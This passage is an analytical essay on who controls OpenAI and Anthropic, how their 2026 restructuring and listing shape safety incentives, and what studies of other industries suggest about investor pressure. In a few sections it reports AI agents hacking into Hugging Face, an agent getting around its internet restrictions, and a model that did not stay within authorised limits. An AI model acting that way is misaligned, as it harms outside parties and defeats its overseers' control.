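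OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business but keep a stake in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had to be satisfied that this was fair to the charity. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, removed the cap on investors' returns, and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake.

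Under California's agreement with OpenAI, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that otherwise meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. According to CNA, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation also requires the board to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

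The investors got the conversion and the uncapped returns they wanted, but they did not get rid of the non-profit. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. This is evidence that investor pressure has limits when someone outside the company can refuse.

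These protections have gaps. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where Aprill thinks the potential profits could dazzle them. OpenAI has tried to address this by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sit only on the foundation's board. Similarly, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. However, under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in if it wants to stop a release.

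The conditions could also change. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see it go back to the attorneys general for easier terms. OpenAI has since delayed its listing.

### Who controls Anthropic

The OpenAI crisis led Anthropic's clients and investors to ask its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he said it couldn't. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson gave as one reason that the body that protects Anthropic's mission could not remove the company's chief executive.

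That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that can appoint directors of Anthropic. Its experts gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust. The trust has room for five trustees. When Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no shares in the company. They therefore lose nothing if a delay lowers the share price.

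Anthropic's prospectus divides control among five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F (a single share) | A company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
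| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | Generally nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, counting options and similar rights. At the offer price, that was roughly 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Their 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on this stake, and issuing more shares won't dilute their voting power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

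The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him, and they would face the same question OpenAI's board faced in 2023 about whether the staff would stay.

It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. If executives can release a model without asking the board, the trust can mainly just threaten to replace directors afterwards. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of the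 drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

It has become harder for investors to change the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out. Fortune reported in June 2026 that investors could still end the trust this way. According to NPR, dissolving it now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz describes the second requirement differently, saying the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

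On either account, outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, and a single founder can save it. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic well against impatient shareholders, but much less against founders who come to care more about money or become convinced that a risky release is right. Frazier called the selection of trustees a gamble on their character, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

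The founders' control ends once most of them have left and their Class F share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. This slows any attempt to take over the company through the elected seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic by then, but he thinks its membership makes it look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

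Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public purpose, and that its structure could prevent a merger or takeover that shareholders would like. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft, seen by Reuters, in which the company said its decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits, so the warning isn't a promise to make such decisions, but it would make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic had misled her.

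### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold stock. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, but its total later reached $85.7 billion because its banks used an option to sell additional shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Whether Anthropic holds the record therefore depends on which SpaceX figure is used.

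The new public shareholders can't vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. So can the company's 5,300 employees, who hold an estimated $232 billion in stock. If an engineer owns $10 million of stock and a safety delay lowers the price by 10%, she loses $1 million on paper within minutes of the announcement. Before the listing, the shares had no daily price, so such a loss would have been much less visible.

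Tallarita told NPR that this could turn into a conflict over safety. If the trust's directors wanted to delay an advanced model for a few months of tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 without any formal right to do so, and Anthropic's founders and staff may have such a right.

The staff could also press for caution. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement showed that such worries are common among employees of frontier companies. An employee who believes a release could cause a catastrophe has more to lose than her shares. Whether the staff press for caution will probably depend on how dangerous they think the particular model is.

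Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies at the same price. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Observer notes that several of these companies could benefit if Anthropic's growth increases demand for their chips and cloud services.

These investors' lack of votes matters less because Anthropic depends on some of them for computing power. If Anthropic paused for a long time, Nvidia would lose money on both its Anthropic shares and unsold chips. But a supplier that threatened Anthropic might lose a very large customer to a competitor. Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud companies it deals with, so none of them has as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

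### Who could enforce the public benefit

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each gets. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

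This lets directors defend very different decisions. A board could justify delaying a model by saying that humanity benefits from more testing, or releasing it by saying that humanity benefits from having a careful company in the lead. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

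Anthropic says in its filing that the law protects directors from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. A court would therefore look much more at whether the directors considered the public than at whether they decided correctly.

Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the public benefit, and they must hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. Two per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion at the offer price, so the $2 million threshold is much easier to meet. Investors would need about 24,000 shares at $83 each, and they can pool their holdings. A charity worried about AI could buy enough stock to bring a case, as could many of Anthropic's employees. But someone harmed by an Anthropic model can't use this rule without meeting the same threshold, and most shareholders have little reason to sue a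 company for putting their profits ahead of the public benefit.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation only in 2013, and its courts have decided very few cases about it. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that such a company doesn't have to accept the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference to ABC News with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for such an important forum, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down.

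So the duty is better at protecting directors who want to turn down money than at forcing reluctant ones to do so. This somewhat weakens the investor claim, because executives can no longer say that the law requires them to maximise profit, but it does very little to restrain executives who don't want to be cautious.

The law doesn't require an independent audit either. A public benefit corporation must set standards for its mission and report on its progress at least every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes further by promising annual reports, and it ends with commentary from the trust. But Anthropic assesses itself against five goals it chose, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits to everyone. Such reports would be more useful if the trust set the measures in advance and someone outside the company collected the data.

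OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect because California's attorney general is a party to the agreement and can get involved without owning shares. The attorney general has this power because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official has the same power over it.

### Evidence from other industries

AI companies have not been large for long enough to show statistically how their owners affect safety, but other industries have longer records. In 2021, Atul Gupta and colleagues studied American nursing homes. Private-equity firms, which buy whole companies and usually aim to sell them at a profit some years later, had acquired many of these homes. The researchers compared homes before and after a buyout with homes that did not change hands. Sicker patients might choose different homes from healthier ones, so the researchers also used how far each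 patient lived from the homes to separate a home's effect from the condition of its patients. Distance helps because people tend to choose a nearby home, whoever owns it.

Private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised the short-term death rate of Medicare patients by about 10%, an estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards declined, while taxpayers spent 11% more on each stay. The homes spent more of their money on interest, rent and fees to the new owners.

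As with AI, customers find the quality of nursing homes hard to judge, and the government pays much of the nursing home bill. But the nursing homes' owners had complete control and could replace the managers and set the budget on the day they bought a home. Anthropic's outside investors can't do either. The study is a warning about what can happen when investors control a business whose quality is hard to judge, and it would become more relevant if Anthropic's founders and trust lost control.

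Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied pollution, which mostly harms outsiders. In a 2020 article, they used data on US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 to compare listed companies with two kinds of private ones, controlling for industry, location, year and company characteristics. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies backed by financial investors, such as private-equity firms, were no better than listed companies.

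This suggests that having outside investors matters more than being listed on the stock market. If so, Anthropic's listing may have changed less than it seems, because the company had already raised over a hundred billion dollars from investors who expected a return. Founders with 50.1% of the vote might make it behave more like an independent private company, although their wealth now depends on the share price.

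The comparison is observational, and owners who keep their companies independent may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Shive and Forster also found that listed companies with larger boards and more mutual-fund ownership emitted less, so investors who watch a company closely may restrain it, but only if they can see the harm. A regulator can measure a power station's emissions every year, whereas an AI company might appear safe until a rare disaster.

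The newest pressure on Anthropic will be the quarterly earnings forecast. Stock analysts predict what a listed company will earn, and its shares often fall if it misses their prediction even slightly. In 2017 Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested whether managers endanger workers to avoid missing forecasts. They matched American workplace injury records with companies' earnings and picked out the years when a company just met or narrowly beat the forecast, because those were the years when managers most likely had to push earnings up to reach it.

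Injury rates were 5–15% higher when companies barely met or beat the forecast than when they missed it or beat it comfortably. Roughly one employee in 24 was hurt or fell ill, compared with one in 27 otherwise. Workloads also rose, and the companies made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce without immediately losing sales.

The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its injury claims, which made the company bear more of the harm. The study can't fully prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, since a busy year might raise both earnings and accidents. But a busy year alone doesn't easily explain why companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that barely met them.

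AI companies face much the same temptation. Safety testing is discretionary spending, and releasing a model in the last week of a quarter instead of the first week of the next could move some of its sales into the earlier quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second, so its results could easily fall close to a forecast. Unlike most chief executives in Caskey and Ozel's data, its founders can ignore a bad quarter without losing their jobs.

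Outsiders could check whether investors' expectations affect how long an AI company tests its models and when it releases them. If Anthropic published when it started and finished testing each model, researchers could compare the length of the tests with how close the company came to analysts' forecasts. They could also check whether its releases clustered at the ends of quarters after November 2026, and whether the same happened at developers that were still private.

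## Whether executives act for the public good

Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, so they could put safety ahead of profit while the company's money lasts. This helps the public only if the founders want to do so. The counterclaim is that some executives do want to put safety first and have shown this by giving up money.

Dario Amodei makes the fullest case that he acts for the public good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, and was working on its risks by 2016. He had no AI company to promote then, so his early interest in safety is more credible than what he has said since founding one. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

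If all this is true, Anthropic is close to the best possible example supporting the counterclaim. Its founders have the power to act on worries they had before AI made them rich.

### Why costly acts count for more

Nearly every chief executive claims to care about the public, so the claim is weak evidence that any one of them does. Suppose an executive is equally likely to be public-spirited or selfish. If 95% of public-spirited executives and 90% of selfish ones would give a speech about safety, hearing the speech raises the chance that this executive is public-spirited from 50% to only 51%.

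Now suppose she turns down a large contract on principle, and that 50% of public-spirited executives would do the same but only 10% of selfish ones. The chance that she is public-spirited rises to 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or 83%. But if refusing would also please her other customers, perhaps 40% of selfish executives would refuse, and the chance is only 56%. A sacrifice is therefore strong evidence of public spirit only if it is bad for business.

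It also matters whose money the executive gives up. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 9% of the company, so a decision that lowers its value by $1 billion costs them about $90 million and the other shareholders about $910 million.

| Act | What it cost | Who bore the cost | Commercial motive that could also explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of work on its best models | OpenAI's investors and staff | Avoiding lawsuits and regulation after its agents hacked outsiders |
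| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | OpenAI's investors and staff | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |
| OpenAI postpones its listing | Later access to public investors' money | Staff and investors who wanted to sell | Growing losses and nervous markets |
| Anthropic refuses the US Defense Department's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly much other business | Anthropic's investors and staff, including the founders | A better reputation with other customers and recruits |
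| Anthropic's founders pledge 80% of their wealth | Over $16 billion each, if they keep the pledge | The founders and their families | Goodwill, at no cost in voting power |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown | Little beyond giving evaluators access | Anthropic | Publicity, and rules that burden rivals |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Six weeks or more of its lead | Anthropic's investors and staff | Protecting its models from theft |

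### OpenAI's pauses and postponed listing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September another agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

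A purely selfish company might have done the same. A business would be furious if an agent it had asked to tidy its files broke into a supplier's computers, and OpenAI could expect lawsuits if its models kept attacking outsiders. Still, whatever its motive, OpenAI improved its conduct by taking warnings from its tests more seriously than it had in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

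It's hard to say how much the pauses cost. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If she was right, the pauses cost little and are weak evidence of anyone's motives. OpenAI's revenue reportedly stalled that autumn, but GPT-6.2's weak debut could explain much of the stall.

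Altman's refusal to take OpenAI public looks like a bigger sacrifice. On 11 September, he said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be unwise to go public then (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). At the end of the month, he added that OpenAI first had to be able to make "confident safety claims" (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*). He feared a listing would add pressure to put investors' expectations ahead of safety.

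However, OpenAI was already moving towards a later listing before he gave this reason. Ma notes that The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was the fall in SpaceX's shares after SpaceX listed. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or possibly earlier if business kept improving, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

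OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay its listing. It had raised $122 billion in March and didn't need more money immediately. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, which would have made it harder to get a good price for its shares. Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, but it probably wasn't the original reason for the delay.

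Altman still had investors to satisfy despite the delay. When he made his remarks about safety claims, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. They can't sell their shares within minutes of bad news, but they also expect a return.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms

Anthropic's terms of use banned the US military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), the Defense Department tried to renegotiate these restrictions and Anthropic refused. The department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which also threatened its business with military contractors. On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action, finding that it was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

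The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February. The label could have cost Anthropic far more. Before the company gave its final answer, defence officials had threatened to use the label, so the executives knew they were risking more than one contract, and they couldn't count on a judge to help them.

Anthropic's leaders also had something to gain. The dispute made the company look principled to people who dislike military AI, and its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. But entering the dispute for publicity would have been reckless, because a hostile government can badly damage a company. The dispute is the best evidence in the table that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle.

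The dispute also allows a rough comparison of executives under similar pressure. Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. So Anthropic's leaders behaved differently from OpenAI's, as one would expect if character matters. But the military still got an advanced model, so the refusal affected Anthropic's own conduct more than what the government could do.

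Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month that it stood up to the Pentagon. Its leaders may be willing to lose a customer over a principle but much less willing to fall behind other AI developers.

### The founders' wealth pledge

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, so each would give away more than $16 billion and keep more than $4 billion. If they follow through, this is strong evidence that they don't want the money mainly to spend on themselves.

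The pledge does less to remove the temptation to put growth first. Suppose a safety delay lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%. A founder with $20 billion loses $2 billion, of which she would have kept $400 million and given $1.6 billion to charity. If she thinks her donations will save many lives, she may mind losing the charitable money more than losing her own. A generous founder can therefore be as reluctant as a greedy one to delay a profitable model.

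Founders may also want power or fame, and the pledge does not affect either. They keep all their votes under it, and Dubach points out that it does not formally constrain how they run the company.

ABC News reports that Anthropic itself has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund. That is about $75 billion at the offer price. All shareholders bear this cost, including those who bought in November, so it is weaker evidence about the founders than the pledge of their own wealth.

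### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, two months before Anthropic's listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

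Readers disagreed about why he wrote the essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings that range from a marketing ploy before the listing to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. The essay could be sincere and also help to sell shares.

The essay committed Anthropic to only one new step, accepting embedded evaluators. The slowdown depended on other companies and governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but points out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since it already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He doubts that evaluators without legal powers could stay independent, because if they earned much less than the Anthropic staff beside them, they would eventually apply for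 jobs there.

A harder test followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. In remarks quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

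Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it continued smaller-scale research, and Amodei admitted this would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The most thorough sceptical account, *Same Song, New Ticker* on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress and reduce revenue. No outsider saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The products it could sell that quarter had already come out on time, including two new models ten days before the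 listing.

The earlier disclosure is some evidence in Amodei's favor. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, and it did so before it raised money from the public. It also told investors about the delay when the news could still have lowered the price they paid.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think the delay was a disaster, but some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes. The founders couldn't have sold quickly at the higher price anyway, because they have agreed to hold their shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

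Anthropic may have given up more through a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei said in October that the company had held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from February to June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If he is right about the lead, the delay was a serious sacrifice, although Anthropic let selected organisations use the model from April. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone, and it would have faced public fury if criminals had used the model to attack hospitals.

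### Pressure, resignations and private records

Amodei has admitted that commercial pressure is hard to resist. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in February that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than others. He has also said that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, it would lose and stop existing as a company.

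Admitting a weakness makes Amodei more believable than praising himself would, but the admission is also a convenient excuse, since a company fighting for survival can justify almost anything. This excuse was much weaker by November. On the day of the listing, he said the money had strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This matches Shleifer's prediction that richer firms can afford to behave better, so Anthropic should now be more willing to accept long delays than it was in February.

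Employees who resign over safety also give something up, and they know things that outsiders don't. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and at first refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

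Leike went to Anthropic, which suggests that he saw a real difference between the two companies. But in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of acting irresponsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Nolan describes several other prominent safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

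These people gave up money or good jobs, so they probably believe what they say. They are a less reliable guide to what their colleagues think, because thousands of others stayed and rarely explain why. Some stay for the money, while others think they can do more good inside. Coxon's complaint could be right even if his former bosses aren't greedy. They may have sincerely judged the same risks acceptable.

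Court documents reveal more about what founders say in private. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. *Musk v. OpenAI* made public old emails and the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

In 2017 Brockman, Altman, Musk and the scientist Ilya Sutskever were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. Brockman asked in his diary what would bring him a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. The founders didn't fully trust each other. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would end up with absolute control of the technology, and they asked Altman whether building advanced AI was really his main motivation.

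Each side's lawyers chose documents that helped their case, and OpenAI has complained that Musk's side quoted the diary out of context. The notes are also nine years old, so they don't prove what anyone wants now. But they make it implausible that founders are simply either sincere or greedy, since the same man was thinking about his fortune and his conscience within a few months. And if people who worked with Altman every day couldn't tell what drove him, an investor or a journalist is unlikely to find out from an interview.

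### How much the person in charge matters

Even sincere executives may change little if the market leaves them no choice. In a 2003 article, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied how much individual managers matter by following more than 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American companies. They checked whether the companies' decisions changed in similar ways when the same person arrived. For example, a manager who makes many acquisitions at one company may do the same at the next.

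They found such personal styles in investment, borrowing, acquisitions and cost-cutting. After they accounted for lasting differences between firms, adding the managers' identities explained, on average, roughly four percentage points more of the variation in these decisions. That is enough to matter, but much less than people would expect if they believed the popular image of the all-powerful boss.

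Even this may overstate the managers' influence. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for making acquisitions, and the new manager then appears to have caused the expansion. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by studying chief executives who left for reasons boards do not plan, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures. They changed more when the board had forced the chief executive out, which suggests that boards often choose a new direction and then find someone to follow it.

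Founders who control the votes are different because nobody hired them to carry out a plan. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and he has let its virtual-reality division lose more than $70 billion since 2020 despite investors' complaints. A founder with that much control could also spend such sums on safety.

A founder who controls his company can act on his own beliefs. In September 2026, days after Amodei's call to slow down, Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may sincerely think that each company can judge its own delays. Meta's shareholders can't overrule him, and Anthropic's can't overrule its founders, whether those leaders are right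 or wrong.

Executives with less control have a poor record of keeping promises to the public. In August 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, that committed them to serving customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved the commitment. Only one of the 48 companies that replied said its board had.

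A chief executive would normally consult the board about a major change in the company's purpose, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most signatories hadn't intended one. They later found that most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Some executives may have thought they already treated everyone well and had nothing to change, but in that case the statement promised the public nothing new.

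With Kobi Kastiel, they also examined more than 100 sales of companies to private-equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider workers and communities. The directors negotiated high prices for shareholders and often good terms for executives, but they rarely secured protection for workers who might lose their jobs, perhaps because the directors' own pay and jobs depended on shareholders.

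Anthropic's leaders have gone further than these executives. They wrote their public purpose into the company's legal structure and risked government retaliation over military use of their AI. But the Business Roundtable's signatories also found their promise easy to make, and had trouble with it only when it conflicted with profit.

### When a sincere belief favours racing

An executive who cares only about the public may still race if she thinks her company is safer than its rivals. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build a transformative AI first. One of the chief executives believes the chance of disaster is 10% if her company wins and 20% if the other does, which makes the overall risk 15%. She thinks racing would raise her company's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but the haste would add 1 percentage point to the overall risk. The risk would then be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%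 + 1% = 14%, so by her own estimates racing would make the world safer.

If her rival believes the same about his own company, he races too. Neither gains on the other, and each now puts the risk at 17%, which is higher than if both had held back. Neither is acting out of greed. Both give other people's losses full weight (w = 1 in the safeguard rule), but each thinks a delay would hand the technology to someone more dangerous.

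OpenAI began with this kind of reasoning. In a 2015 email released in the Musk case, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. Six years later, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build AI more safely themselves. People who think their own team would be no safer than others have little reason to found such a company, so the heads of AI companies are probably more confident in their own caution than the evidence warrants.

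Amodei rejects this description of his strategy, writing that the "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His strategy relies partly on competition for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

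The mechanism is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and developers compete hard for them. But Amodei concedes that it works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks Anthropic's own practices are still badly inadequate, so getting everyone to copy them isn't worth the extra speed. Amodei says a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

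Sincerity can even make an executive harder to stop. If a fine or a lawsuit made racing unprofitable, a greedy executive would slow down, but one who believes her company is protecting humanity from disaster might accept the loss and keep racing.

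## How courts, insurers and regulators make harm costly to the firm

Most companies take more care when carelessness costs them money. Courts, insurers and regulators can all raise s, which in the safeguard rule is the share of the harm that the firm bears. This has the advantage of working on greedy executives as well as kind ones.

### The case for safety through profit

People who want to use the profit motive to make AI safer often point to cybersecurity. As break-ins became more expensive, companies began to pay for protection, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. If unsafe AI became just as costly to developers, they would have the same reason to buy tests and monitoring.

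The sellers could also raise far more money than charities do. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in six months, then closed when FTX collapsed in 2022. A business with many customers can survive losing one, and it soon finds out if nobody wants its product.

Market pressure for safety works best when the buyer is also the victim. A company loses sales the same day criminals lock its computers, so it will pay to prevent that. But when thieves steal a hospital's records, much of the harm falls on patients, who didn't choose the hospital's software. A company that sells safety tests to AI developers also has to please those developers, which gives it a reason to test them leniently.

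*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that insurers will tie AI premiums to specific safety practices, as they have begun to do for cyber risks. But it acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures work best, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires.

When a product harms people who aren't customers, the pressure to fix it usually has to come from outside the market. In late December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok began making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 showing children. The users were getting what they had asked for, so xAI ran little risk of losing them. It announced blocks on such edits in January, as California's attorney general opened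 an investigation.

### Damages and the limit set by a firm's assets

Courts raise s by making a firm compensate its victims. They do this well when victims can show what happened. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The files showed which books it had taken, so the settlement could set a payment of about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

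Causation is much harder to prove when a chatbot talks to someone who is already unwell. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms of use. A court has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

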